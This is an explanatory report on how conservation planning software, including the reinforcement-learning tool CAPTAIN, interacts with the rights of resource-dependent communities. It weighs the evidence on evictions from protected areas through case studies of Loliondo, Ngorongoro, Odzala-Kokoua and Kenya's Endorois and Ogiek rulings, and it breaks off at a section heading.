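# AI decision support in conservation planning and the rights of resource-dependent communities

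## Protected areas, the people who depend on them, and planning software

A protected area is land or sea set aside for conservation by law or agreement, with limits on use that range from light to total. National parks are the best-known kind, but the term also covers nature reserves, marine reserves, wilderness areas and some farmed countryside. Governments create most protected areas, and communities, charities, companies and private owners create some. Over the past few decades, planners have increasingly used software to compare possible sites for new ones.

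Many of those sites already house or feed resource-dependent communities, meaning people whose food, income or culture depends directly on using a particular area of land or water, whether or not they are Indigenous. Examples include herders who bring cattle to a dry-season pasture and villagers who fish a reef. How a new protected area affects them depends on where its boundary runs and what the rules inside it forbid.

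### What the categories allow

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation organisations, maintains the standard definition of a protected area: a clearly defined space that people recognise, dedicate and manage, by legal or other effective means, for the long-term conservation of nature. The definition is broad, so IUCN sorts protected areas into six categories and splits the first in two. The names below follow *IUCN Protected Area Categories*, a short list from the conservation campaign Nature Needs Half. The last column is a rule of thumb, since national law settles the details.

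| Category | Name | Main purpose | What people may usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Strict nature reserve | Biodiversity, sometimes geology | Very little; managers tightly limit visits and use |
| Ib | Wilderness area | Large, barely modified land | Travel through, but not settle |
| II | National park | Whole ecosystems | Visit; rules on living and harvesting there vary |
| III | Natural monument | One feature, such as a cave or waterfall | Visit |
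| IV | Habitat or species management area | Particular species or habitats, often with active upkeep | Varies widely |
| V | Protected landscape or seascape | Places that people have shaped over a long time | Live, farm and fish |
| VI | Managed resource protected area | Conservation alongside sustainable use | Harvest within limits |

Dudley, Parrish and colleagues describe the IUCN category system as a typology of management objectives in *Revised IUCN protected area management categories*. A category therefore shows what the managers are trying to do, but not who used the land before or whether they agreed to the change. Category Ib, for example, covers land "without permanent or significant human habitation", in the wording reproduced by PAME, the Arctic Council's working group on the marine environment. This could describe a place where nobody ever lived or one whose residents the government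 has removed.

Many protected areas have residents or users, partly because of where governments put them. IUCN observed in its 2008 guidelines that many are in remote, thinly populated places such as mountains, ice-fields and tundra. Thinly populated land can still be fully used, because herding and hunting take a lot of land per person, and a map of houses will show almost none of that use. Elsewhere, governments drew boundaries around areas that people were openly farming or fishing. IUCN acknowledged that people in or near a protected area can lose rights, land or access to resources because of the protection, and that governments in the past often decided first and informed local people afterwards.

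IUCN also said that some communities see protection as a way to keep sacred sites, clean water or fish stocks, but few of them govern the protected areas. By IUCN's figures for 2024, Indigenous peoples and local communities governed less than 4% of the total area under protection or similar conservation measures. Indigenous and traditional territories outside that area covered at least another 13.6% of the world's land.

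When protection harms people, it usually does so by displacing them physically or economically. Physical displacement is the removal of people from their homes, as when officials move a family from a house inside a new park to a settlement outside it. Economic displacement is the loss of access to land or resources that people depend on for their livelihood, whether or not they have to move. For example, a woman who gathers shellfish may keep her house on the shore but lose her income when the flats in front of it become a no-take reserve. Her loss is much easier to miss than the family's, because a census taken before and after would find her at the same address. It is even easier to miss where tenure (the rights, written or customary, by which people hold and use land or water) rests on custom and no registry records it.

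### Target 3 and the race for area

These questions have become more pressing since December 2022, when the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets 23 targets for 2030. Target 3, often called "30 by 30", commits the parties to conserving at least 30% of land and inland waters and at least 30% of marine and coastal areas. The figure is global, so a single country may aim lower or higher.

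The full wording sets many conditions besides area. The places conserved should include those that matter most for biodiversity. They should represent the range of ecosystems, connect with one another, and be managed effectively and governed equitably. Any use of them must be sustainable and consistent with conservation. The rights clause, which ends the text, requires all this to be done while "recognizing and respecting the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities", including rights over their traditional territories.

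Protected areas and "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs) both count towards the 30%. An OECM is a site outside any protected area that delivers effective, long-term conservation of biodiversity, even if its owners keep it for another purpose. A community's sacred forest might qualify, and so might an army training ground. OECMs matter to resource-dependent communities because a country can, in principle, count land that its residents already look after without making it a park. But many countries have no law for recognising such sites, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026).

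The same draft shows that governments have taken up the parts of Target 3 unevenly. About 78% of parties had national targets that at least partly addressed the goal of conserving 30% of land, but only 37% addressed equitable governance and 33% addressed the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. None of the indicators that governments submitted measured respect for those rights, so a ministry can report how much land it protects without reporting on the people who live there.

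Estimates of how much land is protected so far vary by source. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) puts coverage at about 20% of land and 10% of sea. A tracker from HAC for Nature and People, an intergovernmental coalition that promotes the target, uses the official world database and shows 17.16% of land and 9.8% of sea. Marine coverage passed 10% in April, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). The draft global report gives a marine figure above 20%, but only because it excludes the high seas, where there is very little protection. The draft estimates that existing national pledges would raise land coverage to about 23% by 2030, while Campaign for Nature expects pledges at sea to bring marine coverage to only around 12%. The quality of protection is harder to judge than its extent, because fewer than 7% of protected and conserved areas have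 reported any assessment of how well their management works.

Governments reviewed their progress at COP17, the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The final global report gave Target 3 an overall score of 0.38 out of a possible 1. Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, summarises the basis for the score: countries rated half of their relevant national targets as achieved or on track, but the indicators put the world only a quarter of the way to the global target. Monitoring of Indigenous and local territories was low. In the review they adopted at the end of the conference, governments expressed "deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets without much faster action (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026).

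Governments responded by agreeing the Yerevan Pathway, a set of priorities up to 2030. The official press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists these as tackling subsidies that harm nature, giving developing countries more financial, scientific and technical support, bringing national budgets into line with the framework, and strengthening monitoring, reporting and review. The list does not include tenure or consent, although governments separately agreed working rules for a new permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities.

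Expanding protected areas from today's coverage to 30% of land would mean adding an area larger than Canada in about four years. It would also mean protecting different kinds of land. In 2008 IUCN listed gaps in forests, grasslands, deserts, fresh waters and coasts, and Campaign for Nature still finds only 13% of grasslands under protection. People graze animals, farm and fish in such places, so protecting the next tenth of the world's land will probably affect more livelihoods per square kilometre than protecting ice fields and mountaintops did. This is an inference from the map, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to look closely at how planners pick sites.

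### From ad hoc choice to systematic planning

For most of the twentieth century, governments chose protected areas ad hoc. They would protect a valley because it was beautiful, because a landowner gave it away, because a campaign succeeded, or because nobody wanted to farm or log it. As a result, they protected a great deal of rock and ice but left many species with no protected habitat.

The ecologists Chris Margules and Robert Pressey set out the alternative in "Systematic conservation planning", an article in *Nature* in 2000. They proposed that planners gather data on the biodiversity of a whole region, set explicit goals for it, and check what the existing reserves already achieve before selecting new areas to fill the gaps. Planners would then carry out the plan and maintain the reserves. The approach was new in requiring planners to state in advance what they were trying to protect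 and how much of it, so that other people could check the choice.

To select places, planners divide the region into planning units, which are cells or parcels on the map that the software can select or leave out. They then set targets, in a narrower sense than the UN's, such as 20% of every type of forest or enough habitat for 500 breeding pairs of some bird. Using software to rank or select places from data on species, costs and threats is called spatial conservation prioritization.

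Planning software relies on complementarity, which means valuing a site for what it adds to the sites already chosen. Suppose a planner can protect two of three sites. Site A has ten species. Site B has nine, but eight of them also live in A. Site C has only four, none of which live in A. If the planner ranks sites by number of species, they will choose A and B and protect eleven species, whereas using complementarity they will choose A and C and protect fourteen.

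A site's value depends on what else is in the plan, so a village's forest can become a top priority because of a decision about a forest 200 kilometres away. This can also work in the village's favour, because several different sets of sites often meet the same targets, and a planner can then choose the set that causes people the least loss. The software can help with that choice only if those losses are included in the cost layer, the map of what selecting each planning unit costs. If the cost layer holds land prices, and the village's forest has no price because nobody can sell it, the forest will look cheap.

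### The main tools, and where AI comes in

Four programs come up often. Marxan, which Australian researchers developed in the 1990s, searches very many combinations of planning units for low-cost ones that meet the targets. Zonation, from the University of Helsinki, repeatedly removes the least valuable cell from the map, and the order of removal ranks the whole region. The free package prioritizr, for the R programming language, uses exact optimisation to find the best set of units, or one within a stated margin of the best. CAPTAIN, which Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced in 2022, is trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simulated world with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

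Of the four, only CAPTAIN uses machine learning to choose areas. The other three search for a plan that fits criteria a person has written down, while CAPTAIN learns its own rule for choosing areas, based on a reward that a person has defined. This difference is smaller than the label "AI" suggests, because in both cases somebody decides beforehand what counts as a good result. Both kinds of program will leave out a community's losses if nobody entered them.

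Choosing areas is probably not the most common use of AI in conservation. Much more of it goes into making the data layers. Models trained on satellite images and wildlife records estimate where forest stands, where a species is likely to live and where people have changed the land. Planners then feed these maps into Marxan or Zonation, so a plan may depend heavily on machine learning even when the program that selected the sites does not use any. Errors in the maps can have serious consequences for residents. If a model labels a fallow field as wild regrowth, the rest of the planning process will treat it as unused.

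The remaining use is directing patrols in protected areas that already exist. Software uses rangers' past records to predict where snares or other signs of illegal hunting are likely to turn up, and managers send patrols there. This takes no land from anyone, but it does affect who encounters rangers. Where the rules have made ordinary hunting or gathering an offence, those people may just be looking for food.

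Conservation organisations and their funders already have procedures that are supposed to protect people from these harms, all older than the AI tools. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a people's right to agree to or refuse measures affecting their territory, in advance, with full information and without coercion. In participatory mapping, residents decide what is recorded about their territory and how. A grievance mechanism lets affected people complain to a project's operator, its funder or an independent body and seek a remedy.

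Two empirical questions remain. How much have protected areas harmed the communities that depend on the land and water inside them, and does planning software make such harm more or less likely? Which safeguards, in the software or in the decisions around it, have worked well enough that governments and funders should require them?

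## Counts of evictions from protected areas

A count of the people whom governments have removed to make way for protected areas would be the most direct measure of the harm, but nobody has made one for the world or for any continent. The official world database lists protected areas with their sizes, founding dates and IUCN categories, but when researchers consulted it in 2005, it had no information on who lived in them. Some researchers have instead collected written reports of evictions, which yields a list of places but few figures for how many people were evicted. Others have multiplied the area of protected land by an assumed past population density, and the totals in the millions that journalists quote come from this method.

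### What the written record contains

*Eviction for Conservation* (Brockington and Igoe, 2006) has the broadest collection of reports of evictions. Brockington and Igoe began in 2004 with the bibliographies of earlier compendiums, then added cases from databases, student theses, unpublished reports and their own reading. Peer reviewers of an earlier list suggested more cases, but colleagues who received the list suggested none.

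The survey covers 246 reports, of which 26 are general overviews and 220 deal with particular protected areas. Of those 220, 105 mention an eviction or restriction without further detail, 60 give some account of how people's livelihoods changed, and only 55 examine those changes in detail. Current Conservation's *Eviction for Conservation* (2008), a magazine summary of the survey, adds that many reports give no dates, numbers of people or reasons. Detail is lacking partly because much of the writing on Indigenous peoples was protest literature, meant to raise the alarm, and its writers thought the effects of losing a home were obvious.

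The reports cover 184 of the more than 100,000 protected areas that existed at the time, or under 0.2%. This comparison is a little unfair because many protected areas are tiny or allow farming. Brockington and Igoe estimated that about 5,000 were both strictly protected and larger than 100 square kilometres. Even if all 184 were in that group, they would make up less than 4% of it. The share covered appears much larger when measured by area. In many parts of Africa, most strictly protected land lies in parks and reserves with at least one reported eviction.

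The reports rarely include the number of people evicted, so no total can be calculated from them. The figures they do include range from five families to tens of thousands of people.

### Where and when

The reported evictions are concentrated in Africa, South and South-East Asia and North America. Few are from South and Central America, Australia or Europe, and hardly any are from the former Soviet Union, the Caribbean or the Pacific. This pattern is partly a result of how the two authors searched. They read only English-language work, and more than 60 of their reports came from southern and eastern Africa, the region they knew best.

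However, they thought the low South American figure probably reflected fewer evictions. In the late 1990s, the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs published two volumes on conservation, one on South and South-East Asia and one on Latin America. The Asian volume described several evictions and the Latin American one described none, although both contained many complaints about other losses. Two books are limited evidence, but they share a publisher and cover much the same subject. They thought the low Soviet figure reflected a lack of writing in English, because such a brutal state had surely moved people.

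The dates are just as uneven. Most of the protected areas in the survey were founded before 1980, but most of the reports appeared after 1990:

| Decade of publication | Reports |
|---|---|
| 1940s | 1 |
| 1950s and 1960s | 0 |
| 1970s | 8 |
| 1980s | 24 |
| 1990s | 109 |
| 2000 to about 2006 | 104 |

The only report from the 1940s is an unsuccessful petition to King George VI from Somali former soldiers, whom the colonial government was about to move to make way for Nairobi National Park. The 12 oldest protected areas in the collection were all founded before 1920, but no report of the evictions from them appeared until 1990 or later.

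The surge in publications came from historians catching up on older evictions, so it does not show a surge in evictions. Studies published since 1990 cover 176 cases. The removals happened before 1990 in 109 of them and later in 42, and the other 25 have no clear date. At least 14 of the 42 later removals were from areas founded before 1990, since a government can go decades without enforcing a ban on residence. A new park with no reported evictions may therefore have evicted nobody, may not have enforced its rules yet, or may have evicted people without anyone writing about it.

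Brockington and Igoe suggested that large evictions had become less common. They worried that people would quote this out of context, because many residents were still living in parks illegally and could be evicted if enforcement became stricter.

### Where the millions come from

The best-known figures for Africa come from Geisler and de Sousa (2000), in *From Refuge to Refugee*. They took the area of Africa's most restrictive protected areas, IUCN categories I to III, which was about 900,000 square kilometres. They then borrowed a range for "sparse" settlement, 1 to 16 people per square kilometre, from the economist Ester Boserup:

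900,000 km² × 1 to 16 people per km² = 0.9 to 14.4 million people

The top of the range is sixteen times the bottom only because the highest assumed density is sixteen times the lowest. The method uses no records of evictions. It also assumes that everyone who would have lived on the land left, which surveys of parks show is wrong. In the late 1980s, 56% of India's national parks had residents, and a 1991 survey of South American national parks found people living in 85%. Some of these residents may have been evicted and come back, but many had presumably never left.

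Geisler and de Sousa also tried a higher density of about 51 people per square kilometre (2.1 million people on 41,420 square kilometres), from a study of what Kenya lost by not farming its parks and reserves. Because Kenya was more crowded than Africa as a whole, they halved the results as well.

| Assumed density | Categories I–III only | Categories I–V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 people per km² | 0.9–14.4 million | 1.5–24.5 million |
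| Kenyan density | 45.7 million | 78 million |
| Half the Kenyan density | 22.9 million | 39.5 million |

The Kenyan rows are estimates of how many people the land might support if it were opened to settlement, not of how many had to leave. Geisler and de Sousa called all their methods "at best, gross approximations". They also listed published figures for particular parks, which add up to about 535,000 people. Nearly half of that total is a single entry of 250,000 for Kruger National Park in South Africa. Another 100,000 is for Royal Chitwan National Park, which is in Nepal, though the list places it in Malawi.

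Other writers repeated the numbers without the caveats. Arun Agrawal and Kent Redford traced this in an overview chapter of Redford and Fearn's *Protected Areas and Human Displacement* (2007), a collection from the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), a large American conservation organisation. They found that the journalist Mark Dowie had stated the top of the African range, 14 million, as fact in 2005. Mongabay (2016), an environmental news site, was still using the figure, writing "as many as 14 million".

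The global figures have the same origin. In 2003 Geisler multiplied 8.5 million square kilometres of protected land by the same 1 to 16 people per square kilometre and got 8.5 to 136 million. Agrawal and Redford pointed out that the same calculation would give 10.8 to 173 million with the larger protected area of their own day. They meant this to illustrate a weak method, but the online encyclopedia article *Fortress conservation* now presents it as an estimate of how many people conservation has displaced. The same article attributes a figure of up to 250,000 forcible evictions since 1990 to the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples. The low end of the first estimate is more than forty times the second figure, although they do not strictly contradict each other because they cover different periods.

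The figure of 10 to 20 million people displaced is Agrawal and Redford's guess, based on an assumed population density. They wrote that displacement by conservation was "possibly in the neighborhood" of that number, well below the 100 to 200 million people displaced by dams, roads and other development projects since 1980, and cited Geisler's calculation as an example. They acknowledged that such totals depend on "heroic extrapolation" and that nobody knew the real one. A few pages later, however, they took ten million as a lower bound and multiplied it by $500 a person to get a compensation bill of $5 billion.

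### A massive catalogue, or little evidence?

Given the state of the record, experts could describe it in opposite ways. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Peter Coppolillo's 2005 textbook *Conservation* called the literature on evictions "a massive cataloguing of past, recent and ongoing abuses". A year later David Wilkie and colleagues, who were starting a study of new parks in Gabon, wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" that parks were bad for local people. Both groups worked for WCS or were close to it, so the disagreement was not simply between activists and conservationists.

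Brockington and Igoe rejected both descriptions. They argued that reports on 184 areas are not massive, and that nearly half of the reports on particular places establish only that a removal or restriction took place. They also argued that the reports did not form a catalogue, since the two of them had spent many months searching libraries to assemble a list. In response to Wilkie and colleagues, they said there was substantial evidence of harm from eviction and that the Gabon team was ignoring or dismissing numerous cases.

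They were right about both, I think most readers of the list would agree, but Wilkie and colleagues had a narrower point that survives.

Almost no study had followed the same households before and after a park was created and compared them with similar households elsewhere, so nobody could say how much poorer a park made its neighbours on average. However, researchers don't need a control group to establish that officials moved a family out of its house.

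### The argument over Central Africa

Brockington and Igoe thought the best regional data came from Central Africa, where Wilkie's team was working. Between 1996 and 2004, the researcher Kai Schmidt-Soltau surveyed 12 protected areas in six countries there, and he published the results with the sociologist Michael Cernea. He concluded that conservation had displaced about 120,000 people in the region and that plans existed to resettle 170,000 more. Cernea and Schmidt-Soltau counted people as displaced if they had lost their homes or their access to land or forest. They described most of their population figures as rough estimates.

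Fiona Maisels and colleagues went through the sites one by one in Redford and Fearn's collection, and Curran, Sunderland and colleagues (2009), in *Are Central Africa's Protected Areas Displacing Hundreds of Thousands of Rural Poor?*, extended the critique. Some of their corrections are large:

- At Korup in Cameroon, the survey had 1,465 people resettled. The critics found one village of 189 people, which they say moved voluntarily in 2000.
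- At Nouabalé-Ndoki in the Republic of Congo, the survey had 3,000 people expelled. A census by WCS found only 280 living within 20 kilometres of the park.
- In Gabon, a related report had 14,000 people displaced by 13 new parks. The critics said that not one person had been physically removed, and when they challenged Schmidt-Soltau, he replied that the figure was an estimate, no more and no less.

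These are serious problems for anyone using the 120,000 figure. But the critics were not neutral, since several worked for organisations that helped run the parks, and parts of their own account are open to question. Maisels and colleagues reported no clear evidence of forced removal from any of the sites, yet they also reported that the colonial government moved villages out of Odzala, in the Republic of Congo, when it created the park in 1935. They put the population of Cross River, in Nigeria, at zero because the park's three villages stood in enclaves legally outside it. The 2009 article makes a narrower claim, that nobody had been physically removed from a Central African protected area created in the previous decade.

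Schmidt-Soltau defended his field data in *Is the Displacement of People from Parks only 'Purported'* (2009). By then much of the dispute was about the word "displacement", which he used for lost access and his critics took to mean eviction. In their *Response to 'Is the Displacement of People from Parks only 'Purported'* (2010), Curran, Sunderland and colleagues accepted that the term could cover economic losses and conceded that, for most of these parks, there were no data to count the people who had suffered them. Their evidence therefore undermines the high figure for physical removals but does not show that economic displacement was small.

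### India

Brockington and Igoe thought research on evictions was deeper in India than anywhere else, but it had covered a smaller share of the country's protected areas than Schmidt-Soltau's research had in Central Africa. A survey from the late 1980s found residents in 56% of India's national parks and 72% of its wildlife sanctuaries. By 2006 that survey was out of date, because more than 120 of India's roughly 600 protected areas had been created after it.

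In 2004 the environmentalist Ashish Kothari suggested that about 4 million people faced eviction as India tightened its conservation laws. His figure was a warning about people at risk, so it does not belong in a total of people already moved. It was also unclear how many people lived in and around tiger reserves to begin with. A government task force reported in 2005 that there was "virtually no compilation of data" on the number of settlements there.

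### What a count cannot show

Even a complete register of evictions would be a poor measure of their severity, because a family that received good land nearby would count the same as one that lost its cattle and ended up hours from water. People who slipped back into a park after their removal would be hard to classify, as would those who signed an agreement to leave because staying had become impossible.

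Eviction counts would leave out economic displacement altogether. Brockington and Igoe suspected that it mattered more in people's lives than physical eviction, and Current Conservation warned that attention to evictions could distract from it. Geisler and de Sousa noted that their park-by-park figures left out people who lived outside a park but depended on what was inside it.

Governments also emptied some land before anyone proposed a park there. In Gabon, colonial and then independent governments pushed scattered villages together along roads and rivers, and the number of villages fell from about 4,200 to 2,800 between 1960 and 1970 alone. Wilkie and his co-authors cite this history to explain how Gabon could later create 13 parks in areas where so few people lived. A count of evictions for conservation would rightly leave those villagers out, but some of their families may still have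 claims to the forest, and a map of present-day settlements would not show those claims.

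## Investigations and court rulings on particular evictions

A count of evictions leaves out how they differed. An investigation of one eviction can establish who ordered it, what reasons they gave, how much force they used and what the families lost, so it can prove that a protected area harmed people and show how. It cannot show how common the harm is, because nobody picked the cases at random. Lawyers take cases they hope to win, and human rights groups go where somebody has already reported violence.

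The evidence also varies in strength. Human rights groups work mainly from interviews, often with people who fear reprisals, and governments often ignore their questions. Courts and commissions can hear both sides before they decide what happened, but they may take decades.

Officials, not AI tools, drew the boundaries in all of these cases, mostly before 1990. The cases are still relevant to planning software because a government or park manager would have to enforce a boundary that an algorithm chose, just as they enforced these.

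### Loliondo

Loliondo, in northern Tanzania, borders Serengeti National Park. Its Maasai residents live mainly by herding cattle, and some of their families arrived in 1959, when the colonial government moved them out of the Serengeti. In 2009 the Tanzanian government decided to restrict grazing and settlement on 1,500 square kilometres of their village land. It evicted people in 2009, 2013 and 2017, and in June 2022 it sent hundreds of soldiers, police and rangers to mark the restricted area's boundary.

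Amnesty International's *We have lost everything* (2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed. On 10 June villagers pulled out the boundary markers, and the security forces used tear gas and live ammunition, injuring at least 40 people. Witnesses last saw an 84-year-old man, Oriaisi Pasilance Ng'iyo, lying with gunshot wounds to both legs, and he was still missing a year later. A police officer also died. The authorities charged 27 people over the officer's death, although they had arrested ten of them the day before it happened, and charged another 132 with being in the country illegally. Courts later discharged all 159 for lack of evidence.

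The security forces also drove trucks through huts and cattle pens inside the marked area and up to two kilometres outside it. Wildlife officials then impounded cattle they found inside the area, and auctioned the animals of owners who could not pay the fines. About 60 families were still living in Kenya in May 2023. Residents told Human Rights Watch (2023) that poorer people had suffered most, especially older people and households headed by women.

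Speaking to the media, security officials denied using excessive force and said that the Maasai had been fully consulted and were leaving voluntarily. The government said it aimed to protect the 1,500 square kilometres for wildlife, according to The Citizen's *Blow for Loliondo community as court upholds government move*.

Amnesty International interviewed 45 people, 18 of whom had been in Loliondo on 9 or 10 June. That is too few to estimate how many homes or cattle the residents lost. However, its researcher met three people being treated for gunshot wounds and examined 47 images and 12 videos. This evidence is very hard to reconcile with a voluntary move. A delegation from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Union's human rights charter, visited the district in January 2023. It also raised concerns about poor consultation and the use of force.

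The evictions also defied a September 2018 order from the East African Court of Justice, which had told Tanzania to stop evicting people until the court decided a case that the villagers had brought. The court ruled for the government in September 2022, three months after the evictions. Four villages appealed, and in November 2023 the appeal judges found that the first court had failed to examine the evidence properly, according to a news release carried by Publicnow (2023). The judges awarded the villages their legal costs, but the villagers did not get the land back. The land is now the Pololeti Game Reserve, and in March 2026 a presidential commission recommended that it remain a game reserve.

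### Ngorongoro

In the neighbouring Ngorongoro Conservation Area, the government has relied less on guns. The colonial government created the area in 1959 for herders and wildlife to share, and intended it as a permanent home for the people living around the Ngorongoro Crater, including Maasai who had given up the Serengeti. allAfrica's *Maasai Protest UNESCO's Complicity in their Eviction for 'Conservation'* quotes eight UN experts who say the Maasai were assured in 1951 that they could stay.

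By 2021 the Tanzanian government had a plan to move about 82,000 people out by 2027, mainly to Msomera, a village about 600 kilometres away, according to Human Rights Watch's *It's Like Killing Culture*. The authorities argued that a growing population was encroaching on wildlife habitat. The population has grown from 8,000 in 1959 to more than 100,000, according to The Standard's *Tanzania must stop forced evictions of Maasai*.

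The population's future growth rate is less clear. The presidential land commission projected 3.6% a year, while an independent analysis of national statistics suggests about 1.6%, according to the Indigenous peoples' law programme at the University of Arizona, which supports the Maasai claim. From 100,000 people in 2022, the population would reach about 270,000 by 2050 at the higher rate and about 156,000 at the lower rate. The programme also objects that the commission overlooked the effects of tourism. Annual visitor numbers rose from about 592,000 to 884,000 in the decade to March 2025, and revenue from them nearly quadrupled.

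Human Rights Watch concluded that the relocation, which the government called voluntary, was a "constructive forced eviction", meaning that the authorities made the place so hard to live in that people felt they had to leave. It interviewed nearly 100 people between August 2022 and December 2023 and found that the authorities had cut funding for clinics and schools, closed off pasture and water, and let rangers beat residents with impunity. It sent its findings to the ministries concerned and received no reply.

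Residents also briefly lost their standing as voters and citizens of recognised villages when the government struck Ngorongoro villages off the official register in August 2024. The High Court in Arusha suspended the order that month, and the government reinstated villages in September, according to UN experts cited in the University of Arizona's *Experts call for urgent action amid crackdown on civil society*.

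Some of the best evidence about the relocation from Ngorongoro comes from a commission that Tanzania's president appointed to assess it. Its chair, the retired official Musa Iyombe, presented the findings on 12 March 2026, and the Tanzanian news site The Chanzo reported them in detail in *Only 7% of Ngorongoro Residents Have Relocated, Commission Tells President Samia*. Only 1,678 of about 23,000 households had moved, and 1,559 new houses at Msomera stood empty. The commission found that officials had tried to persuade residents instead of involving them in the planning, and had largely bypassed the elders whose judgement residents trusted.

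The commission backed up two things people had told Human Rights Watch. Officials had offered one house to a man with several wives, although each wife in a Maasai family has her own house and forms her own household. They had also given the newcomers land at Msomera that other people were already using. A government commission had little reason to invent either fault, so its agreement makes both findings much stronger.

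The low number of moves fits the residents' claim that they do not want to leave. It also means that most people affected so far have stayed and had to manage with fewer services, so an eviction count would not include them.

Iyombe's commission nevertheless recommended continuing the relocation, with cash instead of houses and better consultation. President Samia Suluhu Hassan admitted mistakes and said the relocation would resume once the government had corrected them. The separate land commission recommended moving "non-conservation activities" out of the area altogether. The University of Arizona programme criticised the land commission for relying on a disputed government report from 2019 and pointed out that the same official had served as secretary to both inquiries.

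UN Geneva (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination adopted a statement on the Maasai under its urgent action procedure. The committee, whose opinions are not binding, called on Tanzania to stop the evictions at once. Witness Radio's *Tanzania’s surge in conservation investments is under the UN spotlight* (2026) reported that the committee also noted that the two commissions' findings were still not public. Outsiders have therefore had to work from summaries and the televised presentation.

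Residents disagree about whether to leave. In CIVICUS's interview *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026), the Tanzanian legal educator Odero Odero said that party loyalty and payments had divided the Maasai, and that some people had accepted money and agreed to leave. But Ngorongoro's member of parliament, Yannick Ndoinyo, said in June that many of his constituents supported conservation and did not want to move, according to Mwananchi's *Ndoinyo ataja kitakachomaliza changamoto Ngorongoro*.

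### Odzala-Kokoua

The allegations at Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of Congo, concern the park's guards. African Parks, a conservation organisation based in South Africa, has run the park with the government since 2010. The Baka, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, depend on forest in and around it.

In January 2024 the *Mail on Sunday*, a British newspaper, published testimony from Baka people that rangers had beaten, raped and tortured them. The campaign group Survival International had helped bring the allegations to light. African Parks hired a London law firm, Omnia Strategy, to investigate. In May 2025 African Parks acknowledged that human rights abuses had occurred in some incidents, expressed regret, and admitted that its systems had been inadequate, especially in its early years at the park. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and was supporting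 a local human rights organisation.

The admission by African Parks, which employs the rangers, is stronger evidence than testimony alone. But African Parks did not publish the law firm's report, so outsiders cannot check how many incidents the lawyers confirmed, when they happened or whether managers knew. The admission does not prove every allegation, and it does not show whether rangers now treat Baka people better. Finding that out would require independent monitoring around the park. Plans for another park at Messok Dja, in the north of the country, stalled after similar complaints about rangers and consent.

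### Lake Bogoria and the Mau Forest

Two Kenyan cases ended in rulings. The first concerned the Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people who had traditionally herded cattle around Lake Bogoria in the Rift Valley. In 1973 the government declared the area a game reserve and began to move them out. They lost pasture, medicinal salt licks for their animals, and the sites of their religious ceremonies. According to their complaint, 170 families evicted from late 1973 received no payment until 1986, when each got about 3,150 shillings, and many cattle died on the drier land where people had to settle.

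Kenya argued that local councils had held the land in trust and that the Endorois were not a distinct people with their own claim. The African Commission rejected both arguments in a decision that the African Union endorsed in 2010. The commission reasoned that even if the reserve served a public need, the government could have met that need without removing the whole community. It found that Kenya had violated the Endorois' rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development. It recommended that Kenya return the land, compensate the Endorois, give them free access to the lake and pay them a share of the reserve's income.

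The African Commission can only recommend remedies. Kenya set up a task force on the decision in 2014, but it did not lead to the return of the land. Ten years after the African Union endorsed the decision, *Revisiting the Endorois and Ogiek cases* (Nasirumbi, 2020) described the government as still reluctant to carry it out.

The Ogiek case went further, to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding. The Ogiek traditionally live by hunting, gathering and keeping bees in Kenya's Mau Forest. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, says they number about 52,000. Claridge has advised the Ogiek since 2009, so she writes partly as a participant, but the dates and orders she gives come from the court's documents.

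Successive governments in Kenya evicted Ogiek families from the Mau Forest without consultation or compensation. In October 2009 officials gave the Ogiek and other settlers 14 days to leave. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked Kenya to suspend the notice. Kenya did not enforce the notice, and in 2012 the commission took the case to the African Court.

The government argued that the forest needed protection. In May 2017, the court ruled that this could not justify denying the Ogiek their rights, and that they were not to blame for the forest's decline (Claridge and Kobei, *Protected areas, Indigenous rights and land restitution*). It found that the government had breached the same five rights as in the Endorois case, as well as the right to equal treatment. The government had weakened its own argument by giving land to other people, including political allies, and allowing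 logging and tea plantations while it kept the Ogiek out.

A second judgment, in June 2022, ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million shillings (about $1.2 million) and return the Ogiek's ancestral land under collective title within two years. Kenya also had to consult the Ogiek on any future conservation project there, in keeping with their right to give or withhold consent. Mongabay reported that the government instead began demolishing Ogiek homes and evicting people again at the end of 2023.

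The African Court held its first ever compliance hearing on the case in June 2025. That December it ruled that Kenya had paid none of the money, had not finished marking out or titling the land and had not set up the development fund the court had ordered. It told Kenya to act without delay.

Payment of the award may now be progressing. Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that the Treasury opened a consultation in November 2026 on rules for managing the money. Three months earlier, Sayagie's *Ogiek have little to celebrate as evictions, broken court promises persist*, in the same newspaper, described the wider situation.

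Kenya has paid other people to settle claims over the same forest. In August 2026, President William Ruto declared the Mau evictions closed after 13,000 people in Narok South received 200,000 shillings each, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (2026). The payout totalled 2.6 billion shillings, more than 16 times the Ogiek award, which comes to about 3,000 shillings a person. The court intended its award to accompany the return of the land, so the delay in titling matters far more to the Ogiek than the delay in payment.

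Poor compliance extends beyond this case. The African Court reported in 2021 that states had fully complied with only 7% of its judgments up to 2020. Lawyers interviewed for Mongabay's *Indigenous peoples won in court* (2024) thought the figure was probably inaccurate, because nobody tracks compliance systematically and many orders are too vague to measure. Other experts quoted there agreed that compliance was likely very low.

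### Kahuzi-Biega and eastern Suriname

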